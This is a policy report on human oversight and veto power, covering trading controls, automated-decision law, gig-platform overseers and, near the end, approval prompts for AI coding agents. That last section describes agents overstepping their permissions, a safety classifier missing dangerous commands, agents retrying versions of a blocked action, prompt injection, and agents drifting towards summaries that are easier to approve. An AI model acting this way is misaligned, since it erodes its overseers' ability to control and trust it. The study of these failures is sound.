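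In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup's London arm about £27.8 million and the PRA fined it about £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Such fines make it more expensive for a firm to neglect its controls, but they don't give any individual risk manager the power to insist on those controls.

### What ESMA expects of hard and soft blocks

ESMA's February 2026 briefing directly addresses who may change a limit. It came from an EU-wide review that followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which happened on the morning of Citigroup's error. The briefing is non-binding guidance for national regulators, although parts of it restate binding rules in RTS 6.

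ESMA says that firms must have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft blocks. A block that a trader or trading desk can override doesn't count as hard. Traders also shouldn't be able to get around a block by splitting a large order into smaller ones that each fall below the limit, so firms should check the parent order as well as the child orders.

Trading, risk management and compliance staff should set the hard limits together, and risk and compliance staff should be involved in changing them. A trader shouldn't be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit. If Citigroup had followed this advice in 2020, the electronic execution desk would have needed to involve people outside the business before tripling the price threshold. Those people might well have agreed, given the state of the markets, but they would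 have had a reason to ask when the threshold would come down again.

ESMA recommends that traders do more than click to override a soft block, such as typing the order again. This might have caught Citigroup's mistake if the trader had put the number in the correct field the second time. It would also slow down traders who override hundreds of harmless warnings, giving them a reason to press for fewer. ESMA would let firms leave soft limits to traders if the firms train them, but it prefers to involve risk and compliance staff. Monitoring staff should receive an alert when an order sets off several soft blocks.

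ESMA also takes a strict view of independence. The head of a trading desk isn't independent of the desk's traders, and an IT department doesn't qualify either, because it lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader. Firms should also count how often their controls trigger. Those counts could help a regulator see whether anyone uses the controls, but a low count is as ambiguous as a reviewer's low refusal rate.

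### When the algorithm keeps changing

Trading firms increasingly use machine learning, including neural networks and generative AI, to predict prices or decide what to buy. ESMA describes a common arrangement in which the AI system produces a signal and conventional trading software acts on it, often without human intervention. It advises firms to account for the risks of such signals when they design their limits.

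AI also makes it harder to say what someone has approved. A person may authorise an algorithm in January, and the firm may then retrain it every week. RTS 6 requires a new authorisation only for a substantial update, and ESMA warns that many small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. Suppose retraining makes an algorithm's typical order 1% larger each week. After a year, its orders are about 68% larger. Because no single change looked important, nobody has asked the person who approved the original algorithm to authorise it again, even though she still has the power to refuse.

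ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which would help compliance staff question those decisions. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use of AI, so the Act's strict obligations for high-risk systems don't apply, though the European Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year. For now, human control over trading algorithms in the EU depends mainly on RTS 6, which doesn't mention AI.

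### Do compliance staff know enough to object?

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. It found that the technical knowledge of compliance staff varied from firm to firm. Where that knowledge was weak, staff had limited ability to challenge trading behaviour. Some compliance teams also had little oversight of the limits on orders and didn't properly understand how those limits worked.

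Other firms did much better, with compliance staff who understood the algorithms well and questioned the developers closely before a launch. In many cases an algorithm needed approval from a wide range of business areas. This makes replacing any one overseer less useful, because a firm that appointed a more lenient compliance officer would still need the other areas to agree.

The FCA didn't say how many of the ten firms had weak compliance teams, and ten firms can't represent the whole industry. It also reported how much compliance staff challenged the traders but not how often a challenge stopped an algorithm, and even a well-informed officer who asks excellent questions may be overruled every time.

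Even so, the finding fits Aghion and Tirole's model, since a compliance officer who can't follow the code will usually have to accept the developer's account of it. Training might help, but people who understand trading algorithms can usually earn more by building them, so firms may struggle to keep them in compliance jobs.

Hiring experts may also strengthen or weaken the officer's independence. Rare skills make it safer for her to refuse, but if her best outside offers come from trading desks, she may not want a reputation for blocking trades. The FCA review has no evidence on either effect.

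### Who can remove the head of risk?

Some rules make it harder to dismiss the most senior overseers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017), only the firm's management body, usually its board, can appoint or replace the compliance officer, so a head of trading can't fire the officer alone. The regulation also bars firms from paying compliance staff in a way that compromises their objectivity.

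Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, a bank can't remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the directors who oversee its executives. In the UK, regulators must approve whoever takes over as head of compliance and, at larger firms, as chief risk officer. The approval requirement slows replacement and gives the regulator a chance to ask why the previous person left.

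The EU rules don't require the board to have a good reason for removing an overseer, and they don't cover the junior employees who watch the alerts. They work best when an executive wants to remove an overseer whom the board supports, and offer much less protection to a risk officer who has just lost an argument with the board.

### The risk officer at MF Global

Michael Roseman, the risk chief at MF Global, a US brokerage, warned about the firm's trades but lost the argument. People rather than algorithms chose the trades, and Roseman had no veto, because he only advised the board, which made the final decision. But his evidence to Congress describes in unusual detail his warnings and what happened to him afterwards.

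After an unauthorised trade cost MF Global $141 million overnight in February 2008, two consulting firms recommended, among other things, that it hire a global chief risk officer. Roseman (2012) said in *Statement of Michael K. Roseman* that he took the newly created job that August, reported to the chief executive and helped write limits for every kind of risk, which the board approved.

In 2010 MF Global, under its new chief executive Jon Corzine, began to buy much more debt issued by Italy, Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Greece. It used a method called repo-to-maturity, in which it bought a bond and used it as security for a loan that lasted until the government was due to repay the bond. If the bond paid more interest than the loan cost, the firm kept the difference.

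Roseman warned about two risks. The first, which he called capital risk, was that a government might default and wipe out some of MF Global's capital. The second, which he called liquidity risk, was that bond prices might fall before the bonds were repaid. The lenders could then demand more cash as security, and the firm might not have enough even if every government eventually paid.

| When in 2010 | Positions or limits for the five countries |
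|---|---|
| March | Positions below $500 million |
| June or July | Total limit of $1 billion |
| Mid-September | Positions and limits of about $1.5–2 billion |
| Late October | Positions of about $3.5–4 billion |
| November | Board approves a limit of $4.75 billion |

Roseman had some influence at first. In the summer he and Corzine disagreed about the chance of a default, but they agreed on the $1 billion limit and a maximum maturity of 12 months for the bonds. In September, when the positions had grown, Roseman told Corzine they would have to consult the board before going further. The board then approved higher limits.

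By late October Roseman was worried about both dangers. Executives asked him to present their request for the $4.75 billion limit, and he did, along with an analysis of what might go wrong. Some directors thought it implausible that all the lenders would demand more cash at once. The board approved the request on the condition that the firm review the limits again in early 2011.

In January 2011 MF Global told Roseman that Michael Stockman was replacing him, effective immediately. Roseman spent about a month handing over his duties and left in March, so he was on his way out just when the firm was due to reconsider the limits he had questioned. MF Global filed for bankruptcy on 31 October 2011, as lenders demanded more cash and clients took their business elsewhere. None of the five governments had yet defaulted, so his warning about liquidity proved more relevant than his warning about default.

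In his statement, Roseman gave no reason for his replacement and didn't claim it was punishment. The timing is suspicious, but a new chief executive often brings in new senior staff. Roseman described his warnings after the firm collapsed, when he had strong reason to stress them, and he gave several of the figures from memory. It's unclear whether the firm would have survived if he had stayed, because the board had already heard his case and rejected it.

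Rules like the EU's might not have saved Roseman's job either. If MF Global had needed its board's permission to remove him, it would have had to ask the directors who had just approved the limit despite his warnings. Corzine, who ran the company, also chaired the board. Roseman had the power to make sure the directors heard about the danger, but the firm didn't need any outside body's approval before taking the risk.

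Stockman denied that he was a "yes man", and he may have been right. An employer that wants less resistance can hire someone who sincerely shares its view of the risks. The records of how MF Global reconsidered its limits in 2011 would be better evidence than his denial, because they could show whether he pressed the directors on the cash demands that Roseman had warned them about.

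## What do human-in-the-loop laws say about the human's job?

MF Global could remove Roseman without asking anyone outside the company. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since required a human in more kinds of automated decisions. They were mostly thinking of the person the decision affects, such as a borrower or a patient, and they treat the reviewer as a safeguard for that person.

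The job a law gives the human overseer depends partly on whether it requires that she be able to change the outcome, whether it requires the operator to choose someone competent and give her enough time, and whether it protects her if she refuses.

### When a human counts

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to step in and contest the decision.

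The article doesn't describe what the human has to do. Green (2022) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that any nominal human involvement satisfies the letter of such laws. An organisation can therefore escape the restriction by paying somebody to click "approve". European privacy regulators tried to close this loophole in 2018 with guidance that human involvement must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture".

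Courts have since looked at what the human really does. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to turn down a loan application. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still covers the process if a loan officer has formal authority to ignore the score but the lender nearly always follows it. The court didn't say how often a lender has to follow the score for this to apply.

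The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers' work in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said that specialists in Kraków reviewed the allegations and that two of them had to agree before an account was closed, which on paper gave each specialist a veto. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that the human role was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber hadn't made clear what qualified its reviewers for the task. In the Ola case, the Dutch courts applied Article 22 to software that docked drivers' pay for trips it classified as invalid.

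Neither court had to consider what would have happened to a specialist in Kraków who kept refusing to close accounts. Article 22 protects the driver, and the driver's case depends on whether a human really made the decision, regardless of why the specialist might not have.

Companies that leave the human out can face very large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for breaching Article 22 and the duty to inform drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers, as reported in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The authority found that Uber's systems suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud and sometimes permanently removed drivers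 with low ratings. Uber plans to appeal. In a news report on Euronext, it denied ever automating permanent removals and called the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions and other years.

A fine of that size makes it expensive to replace a reviewer with software, but it adds almost nothing to the cost of replacing her with a more compliant colleague, because a human would still be making the decision. The fine can also come late. CNIL's *Automated decisions*, the French regulator's account of the case, shows that the complaint covered disconnected drivers in 2021, five years before the fine.

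The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may automate most significant decisions if they tell people about them and offer human intervention afterwards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and a minister can make regulations about which kinds of involvement qualify. The Act puts into law a test that EU regulators put in guidance. It doesn't protect reviewers whose involvement displeases their employers.

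### The AI Act's overseer

The EU's AI Act describes the overseer's powers in much more detail. Article 14 applies to companies that build high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. They must design each system so that an overseer can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

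This list includes what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. But the Act doesn't specify whether a manager can undo an override, or what happens to an overseer whose overrides are unwelcome. It has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Either person can prevent action on a match by not confirming it, but the operator chooses both people, and the rule doesn't stop the operator from asking a third.

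The Act protects people who report breaches of it, through the EU's whistleblower law. An overseer who tells a regulator that her employer ignores her overrides should be safe from retaliation. But if she only overrides 50 outputs and her employer lets her contract lapse, she has to rely on ordinary employment law.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them that year. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

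### Who may deny care in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22, but several rules require a human to review a case before an insurer refuses care. Under federal rules for Medicare Advantage, which apply to UnitedHealth's plans, a physician or another health professional with relevant expertise must review a denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it. A California law in force since January 2025 bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issue can do so, and must consider the patient's own history and circumstances.

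These rules require a clinician only when a plan denies care, so the plan may let software approve care by itself. A clinician who is strict about signing off on denials can therefore only help the patient. Neither rule covers how the plan treats the clinician afterwards.

A federal rule on claims and appeals under the Affordable Care Act bars most private health plans from basing decisions about hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely a claims reviewer or medical expert is to support denials. The rule predates the current use of AI in insurance. On appeal, the plan must also use a decision-maker who is neither the person who issued the denial nor that person's subordinate.

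The rule doesn't cover Medicare Advantage, so it didn't help naviHealth's coordinators. It is also meant to benefit patients and doesn't expressly give a dismissed reviewer her own legal claim. An insurer can reward speed, or closeness to a predicted length of stay, and still comply on paper because the target doesn't mention denials. Someone would then have to prove that the target was a way of selecting for denials.

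### The answers side by side

| Rule | Must she be able to change the outcome? | Time and competence | Protection if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, as regulators and courts read it | Competence, through guidance and case law | None |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Her involvement must be "meaningful" | Left to guidance and regulations | None |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Yes | Competence, training and support | Only for reporting a breach |
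| Medicare Advantage rules | Yes, for denials | Relevant medical expertise | None |
| California law on AI in insurance | Yes, for denials | Licence, competence and the patient's own history | None |
| US rules for private health plans | Yes, on appeal | Medical advice where the case needs it | Covers hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10(2) | Yes | Competence, training and "sufficient human resources" | Covers dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |

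No rule in the table sets a minimum time per case. An operator could hire an excellent specialist, train her well, and still give her 500 files a day. Courts might decide that her involvement wasn't meaningful, but only after somebody had sued. The Platform Work Directive comes closest to addressing workload and goes furthest in protecting the overseer.

### Protection for the people who watch the algorithm

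Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use software to hand out work, set pay and close accounts. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the EU work through such apps. They cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of that group were later cleared of wrongdoing. If the European figures are even roughly similar, a competent reviewer who was free to disagree with the software would find many mistaken deactivations to correct.

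The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires platforms to have enough people to oversee and evaluate the effects of automated decisions on individual workers. Under Article 10(2), those people must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, "including for overriding automated decisions". The directive protects them from dismissal or its equivalent, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing that job.

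The European Commission's 2021 proposal protected overseers only when they overrode a decision or a suggestion. The final wording covers their functions in general. An overseer who writes a critical evaluation of the whole system should therefore be protected even if she never overrides a decision.

The person Article 10(2) protects works in the platform's office or remotely. Couriers and drivers have separate rights under the directive. So the article does not protect a nurse at an insurer, a loan officer at a bank or a moderator at Meta. Even within a platform, it may cover fewer people than it seems to, because the directive creates three human roles and describes them differently.

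- **Overseers** evaluate the effects of automated decisions and can override them. They have the protection in Article 10(2).
- **Deciders** make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Article 10(5) requires only that "a human being" take it.
- **Contact persons** explain decisions to workers. Article 11 gives them competence, training and authority, but no protection from dismissal.

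A platform could argue that the employee who signs account closures is a decider rather than an overseer, and so has no special protection. She could reply that any sensible reading of oversight includes deciding whether to follow the software's suggestion. The question matters because she can stop a closure by refusing to sign, while an overseer who studies the system's effects every two years may not see the harm until long after a driver has lost his income.

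### What Article 10(2) leaves open

Suppose an overseer at a delivery app company restores 30 of every 100 accounts that the software flags for closure. Her colleagues restore 10 of every 100, and the company wants her to leave.

An employer might let an overseer's fixed-term contract run out. In a 2001 case about a pregnant worker, the EU's Court of Justice held that letting such a contract lapse isn't in itself a dismissal, but that refusing to renew it because of her pregnancy is unlawful discrimination. By analogy, an overseer could argue that refusing to renew her contract because of her overrides is "other adverse treatment" under Article 10(2). The argument is plausible, but the article doesn't mention renewal and no court has settled the point.

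The app might also outsource her work. Article 10(2) covers people "charged by the digital labour platform" with oversight, and the words "or its equivalent" suggest that they needn't be employees. But if the app hires a contractor and the contractor chooses the reviewers, it's unclear who has charged them with the task. The directive's article on intermediaries gives couriers the same protection whether they work for the platform directly or through another firm, but it doesn't mention overseers. An app could therefore drop a strict contractor, much as Meta moved its moderation in Kenya from Sama to Majorel, and argue that it hadn't dismissed anyone.

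The company behind the app might also abolish a reviewer's post. It must keep enough staff for effective oversight, so it can't close the department, but it can cut a team of ten to six and say it needs fewer reviewers because its software has improved. A judge might become suspicious if the four who leave had the highest override rates. The company could also keep the reviewer and send her easier cases. Article 10(2) doesn't clearly forbid this unless a court treats it as adverse treatment.

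Proof may be her biggest difficulty. The platform will probably say that it dismissed her because she was slow or inconsistent, and if it measures quality by agreement with the software, its records will support that. Article 23 of the directive shifts the burden of proof to the platform when couriers and drivers who assert their rights establish facts that suggest retaliation, but it doesn't mention overseers. Courts must be able to order platforms to disclose evidence in any case about the directive, so she might at least obtain her colleagues' override rates.

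Data protection authorities, which enforce Article 10 where it concerns data protection, can also impose fines of up to the GDPR's limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority would first have to accept that sacking an overseer is a data protection matter and not just an employment dispute.

### Four countries out of 27

EU states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver, reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had listed all of these except Lithuania. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation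 of the Platform Work Directive* (2026) describes a full draft law that the Czech government published in the summer, with its main provisions due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late states to court, and in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for delays over the whistleblower protection law. Trade unions also feared that some governments would use the new rules to weaken existing labour law, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026).

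The delay matters to an overseer because a directive binds states, and she normally can't enforce it against a private company until her state has passed a law implementing it. If an app dismisses her in Berlin in January 2027, only existing German employment law applies. The count of four also measures only whether states passed a law, and a law can copy Article 10(2) word for word without settling any of the questions above.

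### What happened to data protection officers

The EU already has a similar job, the data protection officer. Under the GDPR, public bodies and many companies must appoint one to advise on the law and monitor compliance. Article 38(3) forbids the organisation to instruct the officer on those tasks, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. European regulators' guidance treats a blocked promotion as a penalty, and even the threat of a penalty can count as one. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

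The Court of Justice interpreted this protection in 2022. Leistritz, a German company, had dismissed its data protection officer, who was also an in-house lawyer, because it was outsourcing its legal and data protection work. The court held that Article 38(3) prohibits dismissals connected with the officer's tasks, whether the officer is an employee or an outside contractor. A reorganisation isn't obviously connected with those tasks, but German law goes further and allows dismissal only for a serious reason. The court let Germany keep that rule, and the German courts then ruled for the officer.

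In a case against the chipmaker X-FAB the following year, the court added that national protection can't require a company to keep an officer who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest. X-FAB's officer also chaired its works council, which represents employees. Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that the two roles conflicted and that X-FAB could remove him as data protection officer.

Courts may well read Article 10(2) the same way, since it also ties protection to the person's functions. If they do, an overseer will be protected from open retaliation throughout the EU, but protected from removal in a reorganisation only in states that choose to require a serious reason for it. A national rule of this kind saved the officer's job in Leistritz.

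An overseer under Article 10(2) also has more power than a data protection officer. The officer can advise against a project but can't stop it, so an employer can keep the officer and ignore the advice. The overseer can override decisions, which gives a platform more reason to want to remove her. Yet she lacks the officer's freedom from instructions and direct reporting line to top management.

### Green's two objections

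Green doubts that laws should rely on human overseers at all, whereas the discussion so far assumes that they are worth protecting. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies worldwide on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. In his view, none defined "meaningful" precisely. Washington State's facial recognition law comes fairly close, since it requires trained reviewers with the authority to alter the decision.

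His main empirical objection is that people can't do what these policies ask, because they follow an algorithm's wrong advice and reject its good advice. In London, police officers who checked a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, typically to detain people the score would have released, and they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output can make matters worse, because people then trust the output more even when it is wrong.

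His other objection is that oversight rules make bad algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame to the people overseeing them. After Detroit's police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and said the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, yet the people who bought it kept it. An overseer in that position risks punishment if she approves a bad match that becomes public, and may also be at risk if she rejects too many matches.

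Green proposes requiring agencies to justify in writing that an algorithm is suitable before they use it for important decisions, rather than simply removing the human and leaving the algorithm alone. An agency would ask whether the use would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, how much individual judgment the decision needs, and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide by themselves when the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is poor, but the algorithm can do most of the deciding when the decision needs little judgment and the algorithm is good.

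The agency would also have to show that its form of oversight works. Developers would first run quick, cheap experiments with ordinary people, then experiments with the professionals who would use the system. After launch, the agency would keep tracking overrides. The public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could reject it. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

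This would move a veto from an employee the agency can replace to a council it can't. But the council only decides whether to use the system at all, so somebody would still have to catch wrong decisions about particular people. An experiment, such as a test with planted faults, would show whether the overseer notices a wrong decision but not whether she would dare to refuse it.

### In defence of oversight duties

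The privacy regulator EDPS accepts much of this criticism in its 2025 paper. It agrees that oversight can't repair a system that is unreliable or violates fundamental rights. It wants public review before deployment and standard measures of how well oversight works. But it treats most failures as reasons to improve the overseer's conditions. It says operators can act freely only if they "do not fear implicit or explicit consequences" from the organisation when they override a system, and it recommends stable contracts. The paper gives no legal interpretation, so its recommendations don't add to the protections in Article 22 or the AI Act.

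The EDPS would have an organisation treat a system as if it acted by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Under the EDPS's approach, the police couldn't cite the officers' formal freedom to disagree as proof of human control.

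The EDPS also presents a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be mistaken or self-interested. He suggests, among other things, limiting their terms or rotating them so that they don't grow too close to the organisation. A fixed term gives the operator no extra threat to use against an overseer, provided that the operator can't shorten it and doesn't control the overseer's next job. The danger is that an operator who can renew terms may use renewal as a reward.

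The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer another reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They criticize how lawmakers add humans to automated systems, but point out that correcting errors is only one reason to do so. A human can also keep a process going when the software fails, slow it down, give reasons, or treat the affected person with respect. A reviewer who predicts fraud by drivers no better than the algorithm does could still listen to a driver before he loses his income. This only partly answers Green, because a reviewer who signs without reading does none of these things either.

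The evidence against overseers is also more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Most of the failures he describes occurred under laws that did not require the conditions Sterz and colleagues consider necessary. Lawmakers have mainly required authority and competence. Almost none have required enough time or made it safe to refuse, so the poor record of human oversight is weak evidence of how well it would work if they did.

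## Who approves what AI agents do and which AI models are released?

A programmer who uses an AI agent on her own project is both its operator and its overseer, so she can refuse anything it proposes without fear of being dismissed. Her veto may still be weak for reasons other than fear of replacement.

### Ninety-seven clicks in a hundred

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files, run commands and go online. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Before carrying out an action that could do damage, the software can show the user a permission prompt and wait until she clicks "approve".

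Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. A plan covers a whole job, so it gives users more to disagree with than a prompt, which may ask repeatedly about one harmless command. Most of the approvals were therefore probably correct. The danger is approval fatigue, in which people see so many harmless prompts that they stop reading them and approve a harmful one.

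Many users switch off the permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

People also let agents do more without approval as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. On that reading, the agent no longer waits for their approval, but they can still stop it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development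 but barely exist anywhere else* gives the increase in interruptions less weight, noting that experienced users didn't intervene much more often.

Few of those interruptions look like vetoes. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The comparison also has a selection problem, because people who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and some may have trusted it from the start.

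### A classifier takes over the clicking

Anthropic's alternative to the prompts is auto mode, in which another AI model (a classifier) allows or blocks actions on the user's behalf. Reading files and editing them inside the project skip this check, since the user can review the edits later. Most other actions go through a quick filter that leans towards blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower second check. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to allow an action.

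In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Before then, an agent could in theory try different versions of a blocked action until the classifier allowed one. If each of three versions of a dangerous action had an independent 11% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 30% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because the agent is instructed not to work around a block and the classifier's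 verdicts aren't independent.

Anthropic also compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

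The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Testers did worse as they went on, refusing about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They might have done better if they had seen only a few doubtful commands instead of a long stream of safe ones.

The testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, not on their own code. A programmer guarding her company's customer database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also benefits from the result, since it sells the agent and reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. Its data from real sessions are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious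 harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The software developer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts but pointed out that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

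In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A programmer working alone can switch back, and if she doesn't, she has given up her own role in approving the agent's actions. In a company, an administrator can choose the default for everyone. Garner Health, a US company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. The company made that choice for them, though many were probably glad to stop seeing the approval prompts.

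### Twice the code, half the comments

When a programmer at a company submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, a colleague usually reviews it before someone merges it into the shared code. The reviewer works for the company, which wants the change, so she is in much the same position as a clinician at an insurer.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer doubled, from 21 to 44 a month. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

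| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate how much code went unread. For every 100 pull requests before the order, there were 310 afterwards, and the number with no human reviewer rose from about 11 to about 99. The number that people commented on also rose, from roughly 39 to 65, so the reviewers hadn't become lazy. They had far more to review, and most of their additional reviews were approvals without comment.

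The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise, which He and colleagues treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But someone has to notice a fault before developers revert code, and reverts don't capture slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands any more. Another possibility is that many of the lost reviews had never caught much. About half of all pull requests got a silent human approval both before and after the change.

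The target put some pressure on reviewers, since each change they rejected was one fewer towards the doubling, but the study doesn't describe any reviewer losing their job for rejecting one. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which replaced human reviewers for those changes without the company having to overrule anyone.

This was one enthusiastic company with unlimited AI budgets, and its developers chose when to start using the tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a milder pattern in a broader sample, public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the typical rate for those with such signs was about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated that gap. Among "fleet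 operators", a label that suggests people running many agents at once, the rate was only about 50% before agents were in use and then fell below 30%.

Some companies no longer want human review at all. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the software company StrongDM instructs its agents, "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Developers in the same study found that AI review helped with speed and quality, but those who used it had no less trouble keeping up with the volume of reviews.

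### Does overseeing wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them. When an agent does the programming, the programmer practises less and knows less about the project. She then relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used the term "irony of automation" for a similar problem, in which operators get less practice as machines do more, so they are less prepared when the machines fail.

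The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may produce agents that write smoother and less informative summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

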